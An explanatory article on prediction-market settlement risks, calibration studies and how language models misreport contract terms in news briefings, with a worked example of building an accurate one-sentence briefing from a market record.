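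Five-minute bitcoin contracts are of no use in news briefings, but their weakness can exist wherever one source decides the outcome at one moment. A "mentions" contract depends on a single speaker's choice of words, and George Santos traded on whether he himself would attend a speech.

Contracts that need several news outlets to agree are harder to rig because nobody controls all the outlets, but they cause more disputes, so a contract's designer has to trade one risk against the other. Settling on a price averaged over a longer period, as Polymarket now does for bitcoin, reduces the risk that someone will change the result by moving the price at the last second, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret the news.

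### What US rules require of contract terms

On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on prediction markets, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule covers which events exchanges may list, and the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the June proposal the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains that the proposal set out how the commission would decide whether a contract on, for example, an unlawful act is against the public interest.

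The proposal addressed clear settlement terms less directly. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* reports that the commission counted objective settlement data in favour of contracts on final scores and season statistics. PTG (2026), a trading-industry group, had argued that settlement should rest on "objective, verifiable data" and was pleased that the proposal reflected several of the group's principles.

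Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* lists two of the older duties that bear most directly on settlement. US exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and they must be able to prevent disruptions of the settlement process. The CFTC reminded exchanges of the first duty in an advisory that Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* summarizes.

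These duties are about manipulation, so an exchange could meet both with a contract whose title misleads readers, as long as the result would be hard to rig. The duties also don't apply to Polymarket's global platform.

### What wrong settlements do to calibration studies

Calibration studies treat a contract's settlement as the actual outcome of the event. Nechepurenko points out that research on prediction markets normally reduces the whole settlement procedure to the final payment.

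Suppose that traders price events perfectly but that a fraction *e* of contracts settle the wrong way, at random and without warning. Contracts at price *p* will then pay out at a rate of

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*)

If every disputed contract in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample had settled wrongly, *e* would be 0.31%. Contracts at 1 cent would pay out 1.3% of the time and those at 95 cents 94.7% of the time. Random errors of this size would hardly affect the middle of the price range. At the ends, they would make prices look slightly too extreme, the opposite of the favourite-longshot bias. Wrong settlements therefore can't explain why cheap contracts pay out too rarely, and may make the shortfall look slightly smaller than it is.

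But traders often see a questionable settlement coming, and then a calibration study won't detect it. After Polymarket's note, the Strategy contract traded below 1 cent and settled at zero. A 1-cent price has a Brier score of 0.0001 against the settlement, which is almost perfect, but 0.98 against what the company did. The 81-cent price from a few hours earlier scores 0.66 against the settlement and 0.04 against the event, so a calibration study would count it as a much worse forecast even though it was closer to what happened.

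One such contract makes no difference to an average over 100,000. It matters more in a study that weights contracts by volume, or in one on a narrow subject such as peace deals, where a few disputed contracts may be a large part of the evidence. Settlement mistakes also enter the data. The Defiant describes a Polymarket contract on a minerals deal that settled "prematurely and incorrectly" in March 2025, and a study that uses the recorded outcome will contain the same error.

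About 0.4% of the contracts in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample ended in a 50/50 split, a cancellation or some other result that was neither yes nor no. Researchers who need a yes/no outcome will probably exclude these contracts, which would also exclude some of the cases where the rules gave no clear answer.

Disputes also delay settlement, which distorts studies that sample prices a set time before it. A price taken one day before the suit contract settled would come from more than a week after the deadline, when only the vote was left to forecast. To measure how well prices predict events, researchers would need people to judge the outcomes of a sample of contracts from news reports, without seeing how the exchange had settled them.

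## How a language model turns a market listing into a sentence

A language model can misreport even a contract that has clear rules, an active market and a sound settlement. The model has to identify what the contract pays on, what the number refers to and whether the question is still open, then fit the answer into about 20 words. These invented examples, all dated 10 March, show errors that can result.

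| What the model receives | What it writes | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Will A invade B this year?", 4 cents | "Markets see a 4% chance that A will send troops into B." | The rules count only an attempt to seize territory |
| "No change", 88 cents | "Markets give an 88% chance that tariffs will stay the same." | The label came from an event group on interest rates |
| "Ceasefire by June 30?", 20 cents | "Markets give a 20% chance of a ceasefire in June." | A ceasefire in March, April or May would also pay |
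| "Minister out by March 5?", 97 cents | "The minister will almost certainly resign soon." | She resigned on 4 March, and the contract is waiting for settlement |
| "Central bank cuts rates in April?", 90 cents | "The central bank will cut rates in April." | The model turned a forecast into a fact |

The "by June" error is easy to miss because the sentence sounds natural. On 10 March, 112 days remain until 30 June. If the chance of a ceasefire were the same every day, only about 5 of the 20 points would fall in June, so the sentence would make a June ceasefire look about four times as likely as the price implies. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a prompt for writing forecasting questions that gives separate instructions for "by" a month and "in" a month.

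Many market titles are worded as headlines with a question mark, so removing that one character can turn a forecast into a statement of fact. Jia and colleagues cite a Polymarket contract called "US announces end of Iranian blockade by September 30, 2026?" that traded at 8 cents. Without the question mark, the title would falsely report that the US had announced the end of the blockade.

A closed contract's status fields can contradict each other. In Jia and colleagues' copy of the record for Trump winning the 2024 election, the contract is marked both "active" and "closed". Its end time is listed as 7 a.m. in New York on election day, though it settled more than 25 hours later. A program that relied on the "active" field could report a finished election as an open question, and one that relied on the end time would have dropped the contract as people were going to vote.

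Recent trading doesn't show that a question is still open either. Jia and colleagues found trades within 24 hours of the dispute in 2,347 of the 2,358 disputed contracts they identified.

### Ordinary words with special definitions

No published study seems to have measured how often models make these errors with market listings. The closest evidence on missing rules comes from *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), which tested models with multiple-choice questions about documents that define their own terms. The models answered each question with and without the definition.

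One set of questions used vocabulary the researchers invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The table shows how often two models were wrong when they did not have the definitions.

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The contracts on Venezuela and Khamenei used "invade", "strike" and "out" in narrower senses than most readers would. Because these words are familiar, the model has no sign that it is missing information, as it would with an unfamiliar word.

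Asking the model whether it is sure, or asking it the same question again, does little to help catch its mistakes. For common words with new meanings, DeepSeek's stated confidence was no better than a coin toss at separating its wrong answers from its right ones. Of 229 questions that DeepSeek first got wrong, there were 93 on which it gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten.

Giving DeepSeek the actual definition raised its accuracy on the invented vocabulary from 70% to 97%, while a definition the model wrote from its own general knowledge raised it only to 71%. A briefing program therefore has to supply the contract's actual rules rather than just tell the model to "consider how the market might define this."

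Real legal agreements were harder than the invented vocabulary. When GPT-5.6-terra saw the relevant definitions, it corrected 163 of its 320 errors but gave wrong answers to 83 questions it had previously answered correctly. Some definitions referred to other parts of the agreement, and some questions were faulty. Models had drafted the questions and answer keys, and when two other models checked 20 of the legal keys, both agreed with only 13. The invented vocabulary is the more reliable test, but its short, self-contained definitions are easier to apply than several paragraphs of market rules.

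Shortening the rules automatically can remove a definition the model needs. When Wu and Xiao had software pick out the passages most relevant to each legal question, those passages included the necessary definition only 29% to 44% of the time. Market rules are usually short enough to give to the model in full.

### Matching contracts by their titles

In *Semantic Trading*, Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025) tested what a model can infer about contracts without seeing their rules. They took heavily traded Polymarket contracts that settled between April and July 2025, grouped similar ones, and asked a model to find pairs whose outcomes would probably be the same or opposite. They gave the model only each contract's question and its start and end times. They ran the test 30 times for each month.

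On average, the model correctly judged 62% of pairs in April, 61% in May, 73% in June and 51% in July. Most Polymarket contracts settle as "No", so a program that always answered "same" could come close to the April and May results. If 73.8% settle that way, as Polymarket reports for its whole site, two unrelated contracts have the same outcome about 61% of the time (0.738² + 0.262²). Capponi and colleagues didn't report how always answering "same" would have done on their pairs.

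One of the paper's examples contains a reading error. The model paired "Will Trump increase tariffs on Canada before May?" with "Will Trump remove tariff on Canada before May?" and predicted opposite outcomes with 95% confidence, reasoning that if one was "yes", the other had to be "no". That reasoning is nearly right, but it doesn't rule out two "no" outcomes. If Trump had left the tariffs alone, both contracts would have settled as "No". A briefing program that made the same mistake could turn a 6% chance that tariffs will be removed into a 94% chance that they will rise.

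Capponi and colleagues also list "by November 30" and "in November" as near-duplicates, but the two phrases mean the same thing only if the event can't have happened before November.

Gebele and Matthes gave their model the full rules, and its matches agreed closely with a person's. This suggests that the rules may help, but the two studies used different tasks and ways of judging answers, so comparing their scores can't show how much.

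### Reading disputed contracts

Contracts that traders have disputed should be the hardest to read. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five models 259 Polymarket contracts that had been disputed and then settled. The models had to apply Polymarket's rules to information from before UMA's final vote. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

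| Model | Agreed with the final settlement | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o with search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Agreement of almost 90% on contested questions suggests that a model given the rules and the news can usually predict how a contract will settle. The true figure may be lower because a web search could have returned the final decision, even though the researchers told the models to search only for earlier information. It is also unclear how well a program would do by always answering "No", because there is no figure for how often the disputed contracts settled that way.

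A model's answer can also match UMA's settlement without being a correct reading. In the Strategy case, the matching answer would have been that the company's May sale of bitcoin didn't count. A briefing needs to account for that ruling, but its readers also need to know that the sale took place.

Wen and colleagues then tested whether four models could predict which contracts traders would dispute. They gave each model 12 worked examples and the rules and dates of 1,098 contracts, half of which traders later disputed. Guessing would have been right half the time, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time. It caught 34% of the disputed contracts and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. About one contract in 320 on the whole exchange ends in dispute, so at those rates the model would raise nearly 190 false alarms for every dispute it caught.

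Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events in the world and that the wording of the rules gives little warning, but their own results cast some doubt on this. GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, which is too far below 50% to be chance on 1,098 contracts. It flagged 46% of the undisputed contracts but only 26% of the disputed ones, so reversing its answers would have beaten Claude. The rules apparently contained a signal that GPT-4o interpreted the wrong way round. It may have treated careful drafting as a sign of safety, although contracts with clauses about unusual cases are disputed more often.

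Mahrous and Di Pietro found a stronger signal with a simpler statistical model. Their model rated a disputed contract as riskier than an undisputed one 78% of the time. It was trained on far more examples and used the contract's subject and type of source as well as its wording. A briefing program would do better to check for a named source and readable rules than to ask a language model whether a dispute is likely.

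### How well AI assistants report the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized a much larger test of AI and news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current events. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

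These rates are a poor estimate of how often a market briefing would be wrong. The assistants had to find the news themselves, while briefing software gives the model a structured record. The test is also more than a year old, and the assistants were already improving. EBU and BBC report that in the BBC's part of the test, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier study.

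The types of error apply to market prices better than the error rates do. Outdated information corresponds to an old price, and a missing source corresponds to a sentence that begins "Markets say" without naming the exchange or the time of the price.

### An experiment on titles and rules

Nobody appears to have compared briefings that a model writes from titles with briefings that it writes from full rules. A test could borrow Wu and Xiao's method of asking the same question with and without the definitions:

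1. Save the full records of 400 open contracts on news subjects. Choose 200 at random, and another 200 because a person has found a gap between the title and the rules.
2. Have the same model write one sentence from each contract's title and price, and another from the whole record.
3. Have people who know the rules invent four events for each contract, including some that fit the title but not the rules.
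4. Show other people only one of the two sentences, and ask whether each event would make its prediction come true. Count an error whenever their answer differs from what the rules say.

The random half would show how often titles mislead readers, and the selected half would show how much the rules help when they differ from the title. A sample of 200 is roughly enough to detect a drop in the error rate from 20% to 10%. The researchers would also need to count the sentences that the rules made worse, since definitions sometimes caused Wu and Xiao's models to make mistakes.

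The model may misinterpret the rules, or it may interpret them correctly but leave out the important part to keep the sentence short. A third version of each sentence, written from the whole record with instructions to state the condition and the deadline, would distinguish between these two causes of error.

### Polymonitor's panel of agents

Jia and colleagues run Polymonitor, a public website that displays their Polymarket data and uses a language model to write briefs about it. Polymonitor splits the model's work into a series of roles, or agents, each with its own prompt.

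Ordinary code first collects the evidence, finds related contracts, runs some calculations and retrieves notes from earlier runs. The remaining steps are:

1. A market agent looks at prices, volume, liquidity and groups of deadlines.
2. A news agent looks for events that could move the price.
3. A settlement agent looks at the wording, the deadlines, the official sources and any sign of a dispute.
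4. A set of fixed rules, with no language model involved, assigns a level of confidence.
5. A sceptic challenges weak evidence, old data and overconfident stories.
6. A writer combines the results into a brief.

The prompts address many of the errors in the table at the start of this section. They require a named contract, its current price, its deadline, a caveat about settlement and an explanation of "what resolution wording can break the read". If data on price changes are missing, the agents should report the gap instead of filling it with general commentary.

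Jia and colleagues describe one audited run from September 2026 with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, but didn't evaluate the briefs systematically. All ten stages finished without a technical failure, but the writer's text contained errors in arithmetic, the age of the data and the structure of event groups. They published a corrected version as their example. They also note that the system's logs "do not independently validate generated claims".

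The audit shows that the underlying data can be misleading. For a contract on the Clarity Act, a US bill, the system held prices of 7.2%, 15.5% and about 6.2%. The lowest came from a trade four days earlier. Prices in an event group on a baseball game between the Tampa Bay Rays and the New York Yankees added up to 299.2%, and several outcomes were close to certain. A program that treated the outcomes as mutually exclusive and rescaled their prices to total 100% would have cut a near-certain result to about a third.

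The errors may have survived because the sceptic examines the evidence before the writer starts, so nothing in the system checks the finished text. To shorten the prompt, the software also cut the number of contracts from 44 to four and dropped all 24 records of settlement activity, which left the settlement agent with little evidence of whether anyone had disputed anything.

One run isn't enough to tell whether several agents do better than a single good prompt. It does suggest two easy changes, leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code and checking the sentence after the model writes it.

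### Two deadlines for one event

Code should do arithmetic such as comparing the prices of contracts with different deadlines. Suppose a contract on a ceasefire by the end of June costs 20 cents, and one by the end of December costs 35 cents. The difference gives a 15% chance that the first ceasefire comes between July and December.

If there hasn't been a ceasefire by the end of June, the chance of one later in the year rises from 15% to about 19%. In 100 imagined versions of the year, 20 have a ceasefire by the end of June. Of the other 80, 15 have one later in the year, and 15 / 80 is about 19%.

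| Question, asked in March | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will there be a ceasefire by the end of June? | 20% |
| Will there be one by the end of December? | 35% |
| Will the first one come between July and December? | 15% |
| If there is none by the end of June, will there be one by December? | About 19% |

A model given "December, 35%" may write "a 35% chance of a ceasefire in December" or "a 35% chance in the second half of the year". Both are wrong, and the second gives more than double the chance the prices imply.

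The same arithmetic explains why a price can fall without any news. If June ends without a ceasefire and traders have learned nothing else, the December contract should cost about 19 cents, down from 35 in March, because less time remains for a ceasefire. The price would fall gradually over those months. A program that compared only the two prices could wrongly report that hopes of peace had collapsed.

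Subtraction works only if the two contracts have the same rules apart from the deadline and the later one counts everything the earlier one does. A contract on a ceasefire "between July and December" already covers the later period, so the software should not subtract the June price from its price. The prices must also come from the same moment. If the later contract is cheaper, the software should drop the comparison and check the rules.

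Small errors in the prices matter more after subtraction. If the offers to buy and sell are 19 and 21 cents for June and 34 and 36 cents for December, the difference could be anywhere from 13 to 17 points, so "about 15%" is reasonable but "15.0%" is too precise.

### From data fields to a published sentence

Here is an invented Polymarket record for a war between two imaginary countries, Norland and Sudland. The software fetches it at 7 a.m. New York time on 10 March 2027.

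| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `question` | Norland x Sudland ceasefire by June 30? |
| `groupItemTitle` | June 30 |
| `description` | Pays "Yes" if both governments officially announce a general ceasefire between 1 January and 30 June 2027, 11:59 p.m. ET. Local truces and humanitarian pauses do not count. An announcement counts even if fighting continues. |
| `resolutionSource` | Official statements from both governments |
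| `endDate` | 30 June 2027 |
| `bestBid`, `bestAsk` | 0.19, 0.21 |
| `lastTradePrice` | 0.26 |
| `active`, `closed` | true, false |
| `umaResolutionStatuses` | empty |

The simplest program sends the model the question and the last trade price. The model writes:

> Markets see a 26% chance that the fighting between Norland and Sudland will stop in June.

The price is out of date, the month is wrong, and the contract doesn't require the fighting to stop. A better program checks these details in the market's record before it has the model write a sentence.

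The program first checks the contract's status. The contract is active and not closed, and a separate field shows that the exchange is still accepting orders. The field `umaResolutionStatuses`, which Wen and colleagues used to find disputes, lists steps such as "proposed", "disputed" and "resolved". Here it is empty, so nobody has proposed an answer yet. If it contained "disputed", the program would leave out the price and look for a news report on what had happened.

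The next step is to check the contract's rules. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a useful checklist in its prompt for judging whether a forecasting question is clear enough to settle. The model must check whether key terms are defined, dates include a year and time zone, numerical limits are exact, and the source will give a clear answer, and whether a technicality could produce a surprising result. The Norland contract does fairly well on these checks. It is unclear whether two separate announcements with different terms would count as a general ceasefire, but that is unlikely to matter in March.

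The program then prompts the model to quote, word for word, the parts of the rules that state who must act, what they must do, the deadline and the exceptions. Ordinary code can confirm that each quotation appears in the rules. This check would catch an invented condition but might miss an overlooked exception.

Suppose the offers to buy and sell are 2 cents apart, and the order book has several thousand shares on each side within 5 cents of the midpoint. The program uses the midpoint, 20%, and ignores the last trade, made two days earlier at 26 cents.

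The last check before writing is the time horizon. The deadline is 112 days away, so the sentence needs the full date. The same event group has a contract for 31 December with offers at 34 and 36 cents and otherwise identical rules. Code calculates a 15% chance that the event happens between July and December, which rises to 19% if it hasn't happened by the end of June.

The program now gives the model the quoted conditions and asks it to describe the event in plain words, leaving a blank for each number. Code fills in the blanks, which produces:

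> Polymarket traders put the chance that Norland and Sudland will both announce a general ceasefire by 30 June at about 20%, as of 7 a.m. on 10 March. The price for an announcement by 31 December was 35%, which implies about a 15% chance that the first will come between July and December.

The program should test the finished text, which Polymonitor's sceptic never saw. One way is to invent a few events and compare what the sentence predicts with what the contract pays on. For the June contract, the results would be:

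| Imagined event | Does the contract pay? | Would the bad sentence's prediction come true? | Would the good sentence's prediction come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments announce a general ceasefire on 20 April, and the fighting stops that day | Yes | No, because it stopped in April | Yes |
| Both announce one on 3 June, but the shelling continues | Yes | No | Yes |
| The armies stop fighting in June without any announcement | No | Yes | No |
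| Both announce one on 5 September | No | No | No |

The bad sentence is wrong about three of the four events. A second model can run this test if it has the full rules, although it may miss the same errors as the first. A person could check the wording when the contract first appears in the briefing. After that, the software would only need to update the numbers unless the rules changed.

If the briefing has room for only one short sentence, it can leave out the December figures. "Polymarket traders see about a 20% chance that Norland and Sudland will both announce a ceasefire by 30 June" still includes the source, the condition and the deadline. The time can appear at the top of the page if it applies to every price.
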